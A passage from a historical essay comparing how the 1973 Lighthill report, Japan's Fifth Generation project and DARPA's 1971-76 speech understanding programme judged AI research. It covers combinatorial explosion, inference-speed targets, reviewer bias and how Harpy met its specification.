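Lighthill blamed the disappointments mainly on researchers' failure to account for the "combinatorial explosion". The number of ways to combine pieces of knowledge grows much faster than the number of pieces. There are 1,140 ways to choose three facts from 20, but about 1.3 million ways to choose three from 200. A method that works for a few blocks on a table may therefore be impractical in an ordinary kitchen.

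Sutherland restated the problem as a search for a solution. If a program has *n* options at each step and the solution takes *r* steps, there are *n* to the power of *r* possible paths. The table shows how long checking them all would take at a million paths a second.

| Steps to the solution | Time with 10 options per step | Time with 3 options per step |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 second | Under a thousandth of a second |
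| 12 | 12 days | Half a second |
| 18 | About 32,000 years | 6 minutes |
| 24 | About 32 billion years | 3 days |

Faster computers don't help much. With ten options per step, a machine a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead in the same time. Ruling out bad options helps far more, as the last column shows. AI researchers called the rules of thumb for doing this heuristics. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who wrote another of the replies, gave the example of going to London first to get from Cambridge to Edinburgh. The rule isn't always right, but it saves looking at every road in England.

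Lighthill knew about heuristics but had two objections to them. He argued that people supplied them, so the intelligence in a chess program was really human. Sutherland thought this was irrelevant, because the researchers were trying to find out how to express knowledge so that a machine could use it. Lighthill also argued that even good heuristics would fail once a program had to know a lot. Sutherland called this "almost an act of faith", since nobody could yet know how much heuristics could do.

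The arithmetic supports Sutherland here. It proves that blind search fails on long problems, but it doesn't show how many options a future heuristic will rule out. But going from ten options to three only postpones the explosion, and in 1973 no program could find its own heuristics for a new subject. Needham pointed to one general result, a theorem by Hart, Nilsson and Raphael about guided search, but doubted that there were many more to find.

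John McCarthy of Stanford University, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", reviewed the report for the field's main journal. He wrote in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (McCarthy, 1974) that researchers had recognised the problem of the explosion from the beginning, although some had briefly been too optimistic about general methods for proving theorems.

### What the categories left out

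McCarthy's main complaint was that none of the three categories covered AI's own scientific subject. He wanted to study how to represent information and solve problems, whether the solver is a person, an animal or a machine. For example, playing chess seems to require looking ahead, for people and computers alike. A scientist can investigate this without wanting to sell a chess machine or explain the brain.

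McCarthy thought chess was useful because it showed which ideas about thinking were wrong. Lighthill had written that a chess program's skill lay in its formula for judging positions. The first chess programmers had assumed the same, but they found that the choice of which moves to examine mattered more, because programs usually lost by overlooking a line of play. McCarthy also questioned the comparison with automatic landing. An airliner has radio signals to guide it and a straight runway that is guaranteed to be clear. Landing on a dirt strip that might have cows on it would need the kind of vision that AI researchers were working on.

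Sutherland proposed that B should stand for basic research. He argued that most new ideas, including programming languages used in all three categories, had gone from B to the other two. Michie compared robots to the wind tunnels that aircraft designers use to test theories. He said that aerodynamics, rather than the building of wind tunnels, is the link between aircraft and birds, and that AI researchers were looking for the equivalent science of intelligence.

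Lighthill's treatment of one program shows how much the categories mattered. Terry Winograd, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had written a program that took orders and answered questions in English about blocks on an imaginary table. Lighthill thought the program brilliant and agreed that it could properly be called a robot, but he counted its main contribution under C, as a new way of thinking about human language. He also warned that "one swallow" does not make a summer. Sutherland replied that Winograd had drawn on ten years of work in category B. Category B will look like a failure in any review that credits all its successes to the other categories.

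Some of the replies agreed with Lighthill, at least in part. Needham broadly agreed with him. He argued that AI researchers were claiming ideas that had come from elsewhere, including from machine translation, which he thought had failed technologically but not intellectually. Sixteen years earlier, he had come across one of the insights about language that Sutherland called "recent", and it was not new even then. He thought AI was too mixed a field for the Council to have any policy for or against it. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical psychologist at Edinburgh, shared Lighthill's doubts about the technology, but he thought AI's scientific value was that it forced psychologists to state their theories precisely enough to run on a computer.

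Even the defenders conceded a lot. Sutherland reported that much British work was about seven years behind the three main American laboratories, and advised against spending a large sum, such as £1 million, straight away. He wanted to support a few good people for five to seven years and buy them an American computer. Michie disputed Sutherland's low opinion of British research and cited an American visitor's more favourable assessment of his own unit. McCarthy, whose career depended much less on the Council's decision, wrote that AI had been "only moderately successful". He complained that many researchers got a computer to do something new and published the result without explaining how the program worked.

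Lighthill and his critics had fairly similar views of what AI programs could do in 1973, but they disagreed about whether a science of intelligence in general was worth having. Lighthill could not settle that question by reading for two months.

### A dispute about what research is for

Agar traces Lighthill's verdict to a principle he held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. In the early 1950s, Lighthill waited sixteen months to publish a paper that founded a new branch of acoustics, so that he could rewrite it for engine designers. Someone with that principle would likely be suspicious of research on robots that stack bricks.

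This explains a good deal, including Lighthill's forecast that researchers in A and C would succeed to the extent that they worked closely with their fields of application. It doesn't fit perfectly, because Lighthill praised category C as knowledge pursued for its own sake, so he was not asking for usefulness in the ordinary sense. In both A and C, somebody outside AI, such as a factory engineer or a brain scientist, could say whether the work had solved their problem. In category B, the researchers set their own problems and judged their own answers. A funder has good reason to worry about that, though much of pure mathematics works the same way.

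In June 1973 the BBC filmed a debate on the report at the Royal Institution in London, with Lighthill on one side and Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory on the other. McCarthy later recalled defending AI's slow progress by pointing out that physicists had studied turbulence, the irregular motion of fluids, for a hundred years without fully understanding it. Lighthill, whose own subject included turbulence, astonished him by replying that it was time to give up on that too. The BBC cut the exchange, so viewers did not see this evidence of how strict Lighthill's standard was.

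Agar also found reasons to be careful with the account of Lighthill as a practical man opposing dreamers. Michie had drawn a very similar map of the field for the Council in 1964, with automation at one end, study of the nervous system at the other and a bridge between them. He had also run projects aimed at industrial uses and helped launch a company selling software. Lighthill's report may have been partly about Michie. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill claimed that the report had helped AI at Edinburgh flourish "while Michie moved to the sidelines".

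### The Fifth Generation's speed target

The Fifth Generation project had clear aims, at least for its hardware. A committee set up in 1979 held well over a hundred meetings to plan it. In 1982 Japan's industry ministry (MITI) and private companies founded the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to carry it out. The planners wanted computers that would reason from stored knowledge, with many processors working in parallel. They chose logic programming to connect the reasoning to the parallel hardware. In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer draws the conclusions.

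Japan's Fifth Generation project measured speed in logical inferences per second, or LIPS. Suppose a program contains the facts that Ann is Ben's parent and Ben is Carla's parent, and a rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. To answer whether Ann is Carla's grandparent, the computer applies the rule and matches each of the two facts, which takes about three inferences. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reports that the goal was a prototype with a thousand processors, running at 100 million to 1 billion LIPS. The best systems ran at about 40,000 LIPS when the project began, so even the bottom of that range meant a 2,500-fold increase.

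MITI paid for the whole Fifth Generation project. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the total at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million. About 8 billion yen went to the first three years, about 22 billion to the next four, and the rest to the final stage. The planners had allowed ten years, but MITI added an eleventh for evaluation and improvements.

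The reviewers in 1992 agreed that ICOT had reached 100 million logical inferences per second (LIPS). David Warren of Bristol University, a leading specialist in logic programming, called this "quite remarkable" in his *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, since large parallel computers hardly existed when the project started. It was an engineering achievement, but the figure should be interpreted with care for several reasons.

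*Parallel Inference System*, ICOT's description of the machines for its 1992 demonstrations, gives the speed of one processor as 300,000 to 600,000 steps a second on "append", a tiny standard program that joins two lists. It gives the speed of a machine with 512 processors as about 250 million steps a second, which is the single-processor speed multiplied by 512. That calculation ignores the time real programs lose when processors wait for each other or have too little to do. ICOT separately measured large speed-ups from parallel processing on some real programs.

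The unit had also changed. The initial 40,000 LIPS counted inferences in Prolog, a language that automatically goes back and tries another rule when the first one fails. ICOT switched to its own language, KL1, which was better suited to parallel machines but did not search in this way. Warren noted that a KL1 inference was therefore not quite as powerful as a Prolog one, but he still thought the improvement was more than a thousandfold.

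The hardware goal was generous in that its upper limit was ten times its lower one. ICOT's largest machine passed the lower limit with 512 processors, about half the number planned. A bigger problem was that the goal was not set relative to what others would be selling by 1992. Ordinary commercial processors had improved so quickly that, according to Warren, advanced ones now equalled or beat the special single-processor machines ICOT had built earlier in the project. He thought commercial parallel computers might also come close to ICOT's newest machines if someone moved the software onto them.

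### An evening at the Tokyo Prince Hotel

ICOT held its evaluation workshop on 3 June 1992, during a conference where it was presenting its results. The programme, in ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992), allowed ten overseas researchers ten minutes each, plus five for questions. A buffet followed, and then a session with officials from MITI. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who directed the research under review, chaired the workshop. According to the guide, the event was meant to collect opinions on the project and to thank the foreign guests for ten years of cooperation and encouragement.

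ICOT's *Preface* (1992) to the workshop papers confirms that the organisers chose the speakers from overseas researchers who had collaborated with the project. The speakers did know the work extremely well, and Lighthill could not have claimed to know AI that well. They also wrote longer reports, which ICOT published with the criticisms included. A separate Japanese working group was evaluating the project for MITI and could draw on the speakers' comments.

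Wolfgang Bibel of the Technical University of Darmstadt gave the most careful account of what he was judging. In his *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992), he described four ways to evaluate a project of this size and explained what an evaluator would find with each.

| Kind of verdict | What the judge compares | Bibel's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant's | Results with the targets in the original plan | Core targets met, but he thought this test nearly meaningless for basic research |
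| Journalist's | Results with public expectations | An unfavourable press abroad, because expectations had been exaggerated |
| Economist's | Money spent with economic effects | "A total failure" for now, with an impact "probably close to zero" |
| Scientist's | The world with the project and the world without it | "An outstanding success" |

Bibel chose the scientist's verdict. He credited the project with its machines and software, Japan's new standing in computer science, the hundreds of young Japanese researchers who had trained at ICOT, and the rival programmes that other governments had started in response. He admitted that readers might consider him biased, because he had shared Fuchi's vision of logic programming since 1979, but asked, "What is wrong with sharing similar visions in science?"

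On a visit in 1990, Bibel encouraged ICOT to work on automated theorem proving. Two years later he used ICOT's theorem prover as one of his examples of how efficient the system was, which is a problem because he was judging work he had encouraged. His method also required him to estimate what would have happened without the project, including what else Japan might have done with 54 billion yen, but he did not try. ICOT's staff had written so much software in about two and a half years that he concluded logic programming had made software production faster "by orders of magnitude". But no other team had written the same programs by ordinary methods, so he had nothing to compare ICOT's speed with.

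Ehud Shapiro (1992), of the Weizmann Institute in Israel, compared the event to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials in the room. Members of what he called the "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another, praised the project and urged the officials to keep ICOT going. As far as he knew, nobody had coordinated the speeches, and he added that perhaps the shared opinion was sensible.

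Agreement among these ten people is weaker evidence than it would be if they had separate knowledge and no common interest. They had been chosen because they had worked with ICOT, and several belonged to a research community whose standing had risen with the project. Shapiro had a stake too, since ICOT had developed its language partly from his ideas. He proposed that ICOT offer research groups around the world about fifty grants of 10 million yen a year to use its software, and reported that the suggestion had "raised considerable interest".

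Shapiro and other supporters had hoped that after ten years the superiority of logic programming would be beyond doubt and commercial applications would be on their way. Yet he acknowledged that ICOT's applications had shown the approach to be practical but not better than the alternatives. He blamed this partly on the shortage of time once the hardware was ready, but more on ICOT's own staff having written the applications. He thought that people who needed a program should develop it where they needed it.

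Other reports pointed to the same gap. Keith Clark of Imperial College London, in his *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* (Clark, 1992), wondered whether ICOT had really needed to build five different parallel machines. He believed several of ICOT's claims but told its managers that these were "as yet unproven" to the outside world. Warren wanted comparisons with the best conventional methods. He wrote that ICOT had to show not only that a program ran faster on more processors, but also that it ran better than one written another way with similar effort.

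Two reports came from people with more distance from the work. Alain Michard of INRIA, France's computing research institute, had never dealt directly with ICOT's researchers before that week. In his *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project* (1992), he praised the machine and its language but was less impressed by the applications, because people elsewhere had done similar things on ordinary computers. Hervé Gallaire, who had formerly worked at a European research centre with similar aims, wrote in his *Report on FGCS Project* that he had never believed in large parts of the grand plan, but had expected to see "actual use" of the technology by the end and found little. Both men had doubts about usefulness, which mattered a great deal to a ministry of industry. Two people are too few to prove that distance made reviewers harder to please, and Michard said that his background was in other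 subjects.

MITI did not extend the main project for as long as its supporters wanted. Bibel had suggested about five more years, and Michard thought that foreign users would need a guarantee of perhaps ten. Kahaner describes a two-year follow-on from April 1993, mainly to make ICOT's software run on ordinary Unix computers, a step that nearly every reviewer had recommended. The decision to give the software away was also popular, but it was made before the workshop, where officials presented it.

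### How the choice of reviewer shaped the verdict

If the two funders had swapped reviewers, they would probably have received very different verdicts on the same facts, because the reviewers applied different standards. Lighthill compared automation research with the best ordinary engineering. The Fifth Generation machines would have looked poor by that standard in 1992, since commercial processors were catching up and little practical use was in sight. Bibel asked what the world would have lost without the research, and British AI researchers could have answered in 1973 that they had trained people, developed programming languages and contributed to a new science of the mind.

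Reviewers can be very good at finding the assumptions behind a programme. Lighthill forced AI researchers to explain why anyone should pay for robots that stacked bricks, and McCarthy and Sutherland gave better answers than the field had offered before. Warren noticed that MITI had organised ten years of basic research like an industrial development project, with milestones and hardware deliveries fixed in advance. He thought this had stopped ICOT from changing direction when it needed to, a possibility that a test of processor speed would never have revealed. ICOT's *R&D History of the FGCS Project* describes new detailed plans being made at the end of each stage, so the managers may have had more freedom than he realised.

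Opinion is a much poorer way to judge how fast a field is moving. Lighthill saw stagnation in category B, while Sutherland thought progress in the same work was speeding up. Both were looking at the same few years and some of the same programs, but they had no series of scores to show who was right. Needham observed that most of the symposium's contributors, himself included, were not experts in AI, and that people outside the field had strong views about it, as they had about machine translation.

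The Council handled its review better than ICOT in one respect. It printed hostile replies alongside Lighthill's survey, so readers could see that his conclusion depended on his categories. No speaker at the Tokyo workshop was assigned to argue that the project had failed. An opponent of logic programming could have asked for the comparison Warren wanted, with the same application written both ways with equal effort. ICOT could have set such a test at the start, before anyone knew which approach would do better.

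## Numerical targets set in advance: speech understanding, 1971 to 1976

In 1971 DARPA set targets for Speech Understanding Research, a programme to build a computer that could follow whole spoken sentences. The targets were more detailed than those the planners of the Fifth Generation set a decade later. In 1976 a system called Harpy met almost all of DARPA's targets. DARPA still refused to fund the next stage, and some of its managers thought the programme had failed.

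### From 10,000 words to 1,000

Speech recognisers in 1970 could handle a few hundred words, and the speaker had to pause after each one. Lawrence Roberts, the head of DARPA's computing office, wanted a system that could recognise connected speech from anyone, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. According to the National Research Council, he went ahead against the advice of a committee led by John Pierce, who had also chaired the machine translation committee. By Roberts's account, Pierce said that making a computer understand human speech was impossible.

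Roberts consulted a group of specialists under Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University. One of them, Bill Woods of the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), described the exchange at a meeting recorded in Science Applications, Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975). The original request was for a system that could handle 10,000 words, any number of speakers and noisy sound, and respond immediately, all within three years. After a couple of days the specialists replied that they couldn't do that at all, but would have a good chance with five years and reasonable objectives. kube-dojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an online history that quotes the group's report, adds that the original request specified telephone-quality speech.

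The group cut the vocabulary to 1,000 words and replaced the telephone with a good microphone in a quiet room. It also let designers restrict speakers to "a highly artificial syntax" and one narrow task, such as searching a catalogue.

There was a good scientific reason for restricting the sentences. Speakers run words together and change their sounds, so sound alone often isn't enough to identify what someone said. Early in the programme, researchers asked people to identify speech sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of the sound signal. Without help from grammar or meaning, the readers were wrong about a quarter of the time, even though they could name several possibilities. Then a computer listed the words in the vocabulary that fitted their partial descriptions, and the readers picked the ones that made sense together. They identified 96% of the words this way, and nearly all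 their mistakes were confusing "a" with "the". A computer with similar knowledge of the language and the task might therefore succeed too.

The group set a limit of 10% on semantic errors, meaning sentences that the system misunderstood. A system could get some words wrong as long as it worked out the right request. For example, if someone searching a catalogue asked, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", a system that misheard a small word but still looked for papers by those two authors would not have made a semantic error.

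The targets also limited computing time to a few times the length of the spoken sentence, on a machine that performed 100 million instructions a second. Researchers took this to mean about 300 million instructions for each second of speech. Carnegie Mellon ran Harpy on a computer nearly 300 times slower than that machine, but this did not count against it because the limit was on instructions rather than time.

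Under the specification, the system was to be ready for demonstration in 1976 "with a moderate chance of success". Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to follow this with another five-year project. The main contractors were Carnegie Mellon, BBN, SRI, the System Development Corporation (SDC) and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory.

### How Harpy found a sentence

Bruce Lowerre built Harpy as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon. His 1976 thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, describes how he compared the design choices in two earlier Carnegie Mellon systems, Hearsay-I and Dragon, and combined the ones that worked best. Harpy's main idea was to do most of the processing before anyone spoke, by storing every permitted sentence in a single network.

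Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, illustrate the method with a miniature language of six sentences, such as "please help me" and "please show us everything". Harpy worked in these steps:

1. A preparatory program turned the grammar into a network of words. In the miniature language, every path starts at "please" and then splits into "help" and "show". After "help" the speaker can say only "me" or "us".
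2. The program replaced each word with a small network of sounds, with a branch for each way of pronouncing it. It also adjusted the places where one word changes the sound of the next.
3. When someone spoke, Harpy divided the recording into short segments and compared the first segment with the sounds that could begin a sentence.
4. For each later segment, it extended every surviving path to the sounds that could come next, and added to the path's score according to how well they matched.
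5. After each segment, it dropped all the paths whose scores had fallen too far behind the best one.
6. When the recording ended, it chose the best path that formed a complete sentence.

For the full 1,011-word task, the network had 15,000 points and took 13 hours to prepare, but it only had to be prepared once. Researchers call the fifth step beam search. Because the cut-off depended on the scores, Harpy kept many paths when the sound was unclear and few when one path was obviously ahead. It usually compared only about 3% of the network with the recording. For a small language at least, this was a practical answer to the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had complained about in 1973.

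Harpy could recognise only sentences in its network, which grew quickly as the language became richer. Raj Reddy, who led the speech research at Carnegie Mellon, acknowledged in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that the method was hard to extend to vocabularies of more than 10,000 words, the size Roberts had originally wanted. He thought better ways of storing the network would solve the problem.

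### Harpy against the specification

The table compares the 1971 goals with the results that Reddy and Erman and colleagues reported.

| Goal set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|
| Connected speech from many cooperative speakers | Connected speech from five speakers, three men and two women |
| Quiet room and good microphone | Computer terminal room and close-talking microphone |
| Slight tuning for each speaker | 20 to 30 training sentences for each speaker |
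| 1,000 words, "slightly selected" | 1,011 words |
| Artificial syntax and restricted task | Requests to a document-retrieval system |
| Under 10% semantic error | 5% |
| A few times the length of the speech, on a machine performing 100 million instructions a second (roughly 300 million instructions per second of speech) | 28 million instructions per second of speech |
| Ready to demonstrate in 1976 | Working on 13 August, demonstrated on 8 September |

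The 5% error rate comes from 184 sentences, so Harpy misunderstood about nine. That is enough sentences to be fairly confident that its true error rate was under 10% for these speakers and this task. The first entry is the weakest, because five people is a small number to call "many". The Newell group had also asked for "graceful interaction" with the user but gave no way to measure it. The comparison of the 1976 systems that Erman and colleagues printed omits it.

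Harpy was slow in practice because its computer performed only 350,000 instructions a second. A three-second sentence took about four minutes to process, and each sentence cost around $5. On the machine the specification assumed, Harpy would have processed speech more than three times as fast as people spoke.

Harpy's accuracy sometimes appears as 91% instead of 95%. The lower figure probably counts only the sentences that Harpy got right word for word, which is a stricter test. Reddy reported that it got 3% of words wrong. With about seven words in a sentence, the faulty 9% of sentences would each have had two or three wrong words on average. This is plausible for a program that chose between whole sentences, because one wrong choice of path through the network could easily produce several wrong words. Another possibility is confusion with Hearsay-II, a second Carnegie Mellon system, which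 understood 91% of its test sentences in late 1976 and got 81% exactly right.

Reddy's tests on a simpler task, recognising strings of spoken digits, suggest how much the favourable conditions helped. At best, Harpy got 2% of the digits wrong. Its error rate rose to 7% for 20 speakers without individual tuning, and to 11% when they spoke over a telephone. Roberts had originally asked for a system that would work for any speaker in noisy conditions, so the programme could reasonably be seen as having solved a much easier problem.

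### Branching factor

The specification fixed the vocabulary size but not how many words could come next at any point in a sentence. Researchers call the average number of possible next words the branching factor. In Harpy's task it was about 33, although the vocabulary had 1,011 words. After "please help", a system for the miniature language only has to choose between "me" and "us", however large the language's vocabulary is.

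Suppose a recogniser has to identify a seven-word sentence, and each wrong word has a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching the sound better than the right word does. With a branching factor of *b*, there are *b* − 1 wrong words at each of the seven points, so the chance of getting the whole sentence right is 0.999 to the power of 7 × (*b* − 1), which falls as *b* rises.

| Possible next words | Possible seven-word sentences | Chance of getting a sentence right |
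|---|---|---|
| 33 (Carnegie Mellon's task) | 43 billion | 80% |
| 105 (SDC's task) | 141 trillion | 48% |
| 196 (BBN's task) | 11,000 trillion | 26% |
| 1,000 (no grammar at all) | A billion trillion | 0.1% |

In every row, the vocabulary is about 1,000 words and the recogniser matches sounds equally well. Only the grammar changes, but the score falls from 80% on Carnegie Mellon's task to 26% on BBN's. A contractor who wanted to pass the test therefore had good reason to choose a restrictive grammar, and the specification set no limit on how restrictive it could be.

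Branching factor is also an imperfect measure, because it averages the number of possible next words. A grammar may allow hundreds of words at a few points and hardly any elsewhere. Some words are also much easier to confuse than others. Erman and colleagues tested Hearsay-II on 34 sentences with different vocabularies and grammars. It misunderstood 4 sentences when using the full 1,011-word vocabulary and a tight grammar, but 7 when using 250 words and a freer grammar. The test with the larger vocabulary also had the higher branching factor, but most of the choice came at a few points in the sentence. A difference of three sentences could easily be luck, but the result still suggests that difficulty shouldn't be judged by a single number.

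The specialists had not agreed on how to calculate the branching factor either. Erman and colleagues give it as 10 in one table and 33 in another for what appears to be the same Hearsay-II task. In 1983 a speech group at IBM proposed a better measure, perplexity, which accounts for how likely each possible next word is. In its paper, as quoted by kube-dojo, the group called vocabulary size on its own "practically useless as a measure of difficulty".

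### The other systems

Contractors tested their systems on three tasks. Both Carnegie Mellon systems searched for documents, BBN's answered questions about travel plans and budgets, and SDC's retrieved other data. The table shows the end-of-programme results that Erman and colleagues took from a later review.

| System | Test sentences | Speakers | Branching factor | Semantic error | Million instructions per second of speech |
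|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy (Carnegie Mellon) | 184 | 5 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II (Carnegie Mellon) | 22 | 1 | 33 and 46 | 9% and 26% | 85 |
| HWIM (BBN) | 124 | 3 | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC's system | 54 | 1 | 105 | 76% | 92 |

BBN's HWIM ("Hear What I Mean") let its users speak fairly natural English, though it looks like a failure beside Harpy. Wolf gives examples in *Voice Technology and BBN*, such as "What is the round-trip fare to Chicago?" and "Cancel Jerry's trip to the ASA meeting." Neither BBN nor SDC tuned its system for individual speakers. HWIM understood more of its sentences than SDC's system did, despite having nearly twice as many possible next words to consider, but it needed over five times as much computing.

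The harder language probably doesn't explain the whole gap between HWIM and Harpy. By the same arithmetic as before, a recogniser good enough to get 95% of sentences right with 33 possible next words would get about 73% right with 196, but HWIM got 44%. Lea suggested in *Contributions of Speech Science to the Technology of Man-Machine Voice Interactions* that BBN and SDC also had too little time to test and refine their systems, because they had pursued more ambitious goals, including a larger part of spoken English. He also pointed out that nobody had a way to tell whether 50% on a hard task was better than 95% on an easy one.

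The closest comparison is between Harpy and Hearsay-II, which performed the same task. Hearsay-II had separate programs for sounds, syllables, words and grammar, which posted their guesses to a shared store called a blackboard. Each program could use or correct the others' guesses, and a scheduler chose the most promising one to work on next. This design was flexible but so slow that Hearsay-II had to discard unlikely guesses early, sometimes including the right one, while Harpy was fast enough to keep them.

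Chance largely determined whether Hearsay-II met the 10% limit. It misunderstood 2 of 22 sentences with the simpler grammar, an error rate of 9%, and a third mistake would have put it over the limit. Reddy reported an error rate of 16% on about 100 other sentences with the same grammar. The two results are compatible, since 22 sentences are far too few to tell 9% from 16%. A target that specifies an error rate also needs to specify the size of the test.

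The fixed deadline also affected the comparison. The Hearsay-II team assembled its final set of programs in August 1976, a month before the project ended, and BBN also made large changes late in the project. Lowerre settled Harpy's structure earlier, and Harpy needed less computing to run, so he could test and tune it much more. Erman and colleagues listed this as one of three likely reasons for Harpy's higher accuracy. The results therefore reflect how finished each system was in September 1976, as well as how good its design was.

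Accounts also differ on whether one of the systems was tested. The National Research Council reports that nobody tested the joint SRI and SDC system, yet SDC has results for 54 spoken sentences. The two halves probably never ran together as planned. SDC tested a system of its own on real speech. According to Erman and colleagues, SRI's system ran only with a simulated version of the part that processes sound. *Experiments in Speech Understanding System Control* (Paxton, 1976) describes tests at SRI on 60 simulated utterances, which compared search strategies but couldn't show how well the system would understand a person.

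### Did the programme meet its goals?

Reddy wrote that speech understanding was one of the few cases in AI where a five-year prediction came true on time and within budget. Erman and colleagues agreed that Harpy clearly met the specification, and Lea thought it had "substantially" done so. All of them had worked on the programme, and Lea was reviewing it under a contract partly funded by DARPA.

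Some researchers and DARPA managers, however, believed that the programme had missed its objectives. The National Research Council traces the dispute to how the contractors ran the tests, because nobody had worked out the full procedure at the start. Several terms in the specification were vague, so supporters could accept five speakers as "many" and 20 to 30 training sentences as "slight" tuning, while critics could object to both. The group also had not fixed the number of test sentences or the difficulty of the grammar.

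The Newell group had foreseen part of this problem. Its report, in a passage quoted by kube-dojo, recommended publicly available speech data so that outsiders could compare the systems' results. One of the smaller contractors, the Speech Communications Research Laboratory, studied whether everyone could use a common task, but each laboratory building a system still picked its own. kube-dojo calls the 1976 demonstration an institutional victory because the sponsor could see which system had met a published target. DARPA could see that Harpy had met it, but couldn't tell from the scores whether Carnegie Mellon had a better approach than BBN or just an easier task.

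Harpy met the 1971 goals on any ordinary reading of them. The critics had a stronger argument about whether the goals were demanding enough, but they should have made it in 1971, before the contractors spent five years working towards those goals.

### Why DARPA did not fund the follow-on

Funding was already in doubt before the tests. In November 1975 Major David Carlstrom, who managed the programme for DARPA, told a meeting of researchers and government agencies that funding was reaching "a very strained point". He expected the programme to end in another year and thought it would probably be hard for DARPA to keep paying at the same level. Harpy's demonstration was still ten months away, so the test results can't have been the original reason for DARPA's reluctance, though they might have changed its mind.

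J. C. R. Licklider, a former head of DARPA's computing office and a member of the Newell group, gave a different explanation, which the National Research Council quotes. He thought the project had met its main objectives, but that this didn't save it because it hadn't produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device". Many people felt that speech understanding was ahead of its time. He thought DARPA had done well to stimulate the field, but that it was too early to push for a workable system.

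If Licklider was right, DARPA based its 1976 decision on whether the technology looked useful, whereas the 1971 goals were about whether a research prototype could understand restricted speech. A system that took four minutes and $5 to understand a sentence did not look useful. But Newell's group had never promised a practical product, and meeting its goals was supposed to be the first step towards one. If DARPA wanted an impressive device after five years, it should have made that one of the goals.

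The computer scientist Mark Stefik said the episode showed "the dangers of prematurely imposing short-term goals and milestones" on an undeveloped field. He had a point, since BBN's more ambitious work looked poor when judged at a fixed date. But the goals also forced the Carnegie Mellon group to finish a working system, and Harpy's search method remained valuable long after the programme ended. Vague terms and untested assumptions about the next round of funding seem to have done more harm than the numerical targets.

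Speech research continued after DARPA withdrew. At a conference the next year, Mike Curran of the Naval Air Development Center said that more than a dozen government agencies were supporting work on voice technology, and that overall government and industry funding had increased. His opening address appears in the proceedings, NASA's *Voice Technology for Interactive Real-Time Command/Control Systems Application* (1977). But the money was moving from basic research to engineering, so DARPA's withdrawal probably hurt long-term projects like BBN's the most. When DARPA resumed funding speech research in the 1980s, its managers and the researchers agreed on the test methods beforehand.

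### What the targets did not reward

The most important idea to come out of the programme was probably the Bakers' statistical method, which James Baker built into Dragon and demonstrated at Carnegie Mellon in April 1974. Baker treated speech as the output of a hidden Markov process, in which the speaker moves through a series of states that the listener can't observe, such as the parts of a word. Each state has a probability of producing each sound and of leading to each possible next state. Given a recording, the computer works out which series of states most likely produced it.

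Reddy reported that, over a range of tasks, Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong on average, compared with 69% for Hearsay-I, but took 5 to 10 times as long. Dragon followed every possible path through its network, so it was certain to find the best one. Lowerre kept the network but dropped the probabilities of moving from one state to the next and gave up the guarantee of finding the best path. This made sense for someone trying to meet the 1976 goals on a slow computer.

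Both systems later influenced the field. Huang, Baker and Reddy report in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (2014) that Harpy's beam search remained the most widely used search technique for decades and hidden Markov models became the basis of the leading systems. Baker and Reddy were describing their own work, but the National Research Council gives a similar account of Dragon's importance. The great advantage of Baker's approach was that a computer could estimate the probabilities from recorded speech, so it improved as recordings and computing power became more plentiful. Both were scarce in 1976. A 1,000-word system that the Bakers developed at IBM after leaving Carnegie Mellon needed about an hour to process one sentence.

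Many experts also doubted the approach. Huang and colleagues recall that linguists knew a Markov process was too simple to describe a natural language, and that AI researchers doubted it could represent higher-level knowledge such as grammar and meaning. But the model only had to approximate the language well enough to pick the right words. DARPA's goals didn't measure the approach's potential, and a manager who judged only by the 1976 scores would have had no reason to go back to the probabilities that Lowerre had removed. Baker had been able to develop Dragon because DARPA funded several competing approaches, including more than one at Carnegie Mellon.

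The error rates also do not reflect the value of Hearsay-II. Other researchers adapted its blackboard design to interpret images and data from several sensors, and to work out the structure of proteins. The programme also changed experts' views of what was holding speech recognition back. Every group Lea consulted now wanted better analysis of the basic sounds, because researchers had made so much progress on grammar and meaning that the sounds had become the bottleneck again. This was useful for planning the next five years of research, but the table of goals had no entry that would have recorded it.

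### When progress overtakes a target

A target can also become too easy. Researchers took the 1971 computing limit to mean about 300 million instructions per second of speech, and Harpy needed less than a tenth of that. Hearsay-II and SDC's system were also well within the limit, so it did little to separate good systems from bad ones. The Newell group could not have known how much computing beam search would save. Managers whose programme beats a target by that much can learn something about the method, but they should also ask whether the target was still useful.

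Later progress also overtook the vocabulary target, though this took about twenty years. By the late 1990s, dictation programs had such large vocabularies that users couldn't tell which rare words were missing. Developers stopped limiting tests to words in the program's dictionary, and counted a missing word as an error like any other. Reddy had also predicted in 1976 that a connected-speech system could be built for $20,000 within ten years. Huang and colleagues admit that this took longer, but by 2014 many phones included much better speech recognition for free.

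## Staged demonstrations and open contests: self-driving vehicles, 1983 to 2007

Seven years after DARPA ended its speech programme, it asked Congress to pay for a much larger effort to build intelligent machines. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan for the new programme, put the cost of the first five years at about $600 million. The plan set dates for a series of demonstrations, each harder than the last, whereas the speech specialists had set targets for a single date. The best-known demonstrations involved a vehicle that drove itself.

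### A pyramid and a time line

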